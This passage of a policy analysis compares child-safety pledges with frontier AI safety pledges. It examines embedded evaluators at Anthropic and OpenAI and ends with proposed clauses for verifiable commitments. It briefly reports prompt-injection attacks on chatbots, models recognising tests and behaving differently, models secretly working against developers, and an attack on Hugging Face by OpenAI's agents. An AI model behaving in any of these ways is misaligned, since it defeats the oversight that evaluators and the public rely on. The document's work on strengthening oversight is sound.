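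Keeping a frontier-safety pledge can also cost a company far more. No signatory of the Thorn pledge wants to sell abuse images, so keeping that pledge mainly means paying for filters and staff and annoying some customers. A company that takes its Seoul pledge seriously may have to delay its most valuable product while competitors release theirs. Companies do sometimes accept delays, and Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. But companies are much more tempted to reinterpret a frontier-safety pledge than the Thorn pledge.

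Some frontier-safety risks are easier for outsiders to test than AIG-CSAM. An outsider who tests whether a chatbot will follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page commits no crime if the chatbot follows them. Researchers can therefore repeat the test thousands of times and publish the failure rate, which they cannot do with AIG-CSAM. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, members of the public found over 60,000 successful attacks of this kind. Developers also report how often such attacks succeed against new models. The rate has been falling, but attackers given ten tries still succeed about half the time.

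Even legal testing of a finished model misses a lot. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks could arise while a company is using a model internally, before outsiders can test it. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

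### Evaluators inside the companies

Partly in response to that attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. That promise goes well beyond anything in the Thorn pledge.

Anthropic started first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

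The ban on vetoes improves on the terms of an earlier review, which allowed Anthropic to block publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this right in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and said that Anthropic had not removed anything. They had seen only the company's internal report, so they could judge its argument but not inspect the evidence behind it.

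METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk claims, while Thorn's progress reports contain no comparable criticism. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. After getting much more access, METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

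Redactions can still leave the public with little to examine. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

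The chair of a committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to provide the full report because the redacted information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Her reason is plausible, since the report was about how Anthropic speeds up its research. But a parliamentary committee could read the evidence in confidence, and Anthropic should offer some public body that option.

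OpenAI announced its programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

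The other two assessors have published detailed terms:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Length | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| What OpenAI can remove | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
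| Other limits on publishing | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor can disclose | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also let it ask them to delay publication so that it has time to fix problems first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible if publication would help attackers. But the delay needs a fixed limit, or a company could keep a finding secret until it had replaced the model and the finding no longer mattered.

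The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious, because only an assessor inside the company can examine those models, while outsiders can already test released ones to some extent. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That gives people other than the company's managers a chance to act on them, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

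OpenAI's programme also shows how quickly a strong promise can weaken. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

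By early December Apollo Research was complaining about its access too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

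Altman's promise was "partly kept" as of early December 2026. Outside assessors have agreed on terms for working inside the company, but at least one says it lacks the access he promised. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion, though he thinks OpenAI may have kept a looser promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signatories pledged to "partner with" independent auditors or evaluators, and a short pilot would satisfy that. Anyone checking OpenAI's record should report both promises, because the company could otherwise point to the looser one.

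Who pays the evaluators also matters. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing power, equipment and office space. But OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends, which gives it some influence over who examines it.

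### Clauses for a checkable frontier pledge

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable. They suggest, for example, that companies report on every commitment six months after signing. The clauses below are more specific, and each would have prevented or exposed a failure in the child safety record.

1. **The company will meet a stated threshold by a stated date.** With no deadline in the Thorn pledge, Metaphysic could keep postponing its stress tests. A frontier pledge could name a test, the highest acceptable failure rate and the date from which no model may exceed it.
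2. **The pledge covers every model the company uses or offers, including internal models and those it buys from others.** Mistral AI put another developer's image generator in its product without finding out what that developer did to prevent abuse. For frontier risks, internal models matter even more, because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it.
3. **The company will publish failure rates, with the number and type of tests.** Google reported evaluating 700,000 responses without saying how many broke its rules. Where the details of a test would help someone build a weapon, the company can publish the rate and show the details only to an assessor.
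4. **Every company will answer the same questions in public, and the report will mark each one it declines.** Thorn published lists of gaps only for companies that agreed to them, so the four most open companies looked worst.
5. **An independent assessor will check the answers, and the company cannot choose that assessor alone or veto its findings.** Thorn did not verify what companies told it, and some of them used its products. A common fund could pay the assessors. The company could redact real secrets, but a public body would receive the full report and decide any dispute about redactions. Any delay in publication would have a fixed limit, such as 90 days.
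6. **The company will report serious incidents with enough detail for someone to act on them.** Amazon sent NCMEC over a million reports that police could not use. A frontier developer should have to say which model was involved, what it did, who was affected and whether the problem could happen again, and a person should check the report before it goes out.
7. **The company will not sue or ban people who test its models in good faith.** Fear of breaking the law or a company's terms has kept researchers from testing for AIG-CSAM. Most frontier testing is legal, so here a company can remove much of the risk by itself.
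8. **The company will keep old versions of its promises online, give notice before it weakens one, and require any buyer to take them on.** Thorn's reporting schedule loosened within two years, and nothing in its pledge covers the sale of a signatory. Notice would also have given outsiders time to object before OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their frameworks.
9. **If the company misses a deadline, it will stop offering the model concerned until it has fixed the problem.** Civitai left known risky models available for download and lost nothing under the pledge for doing so. The assessor should decide when the company may resume, because a company that is losing money every day will be tempted to call the problem fixed too early.
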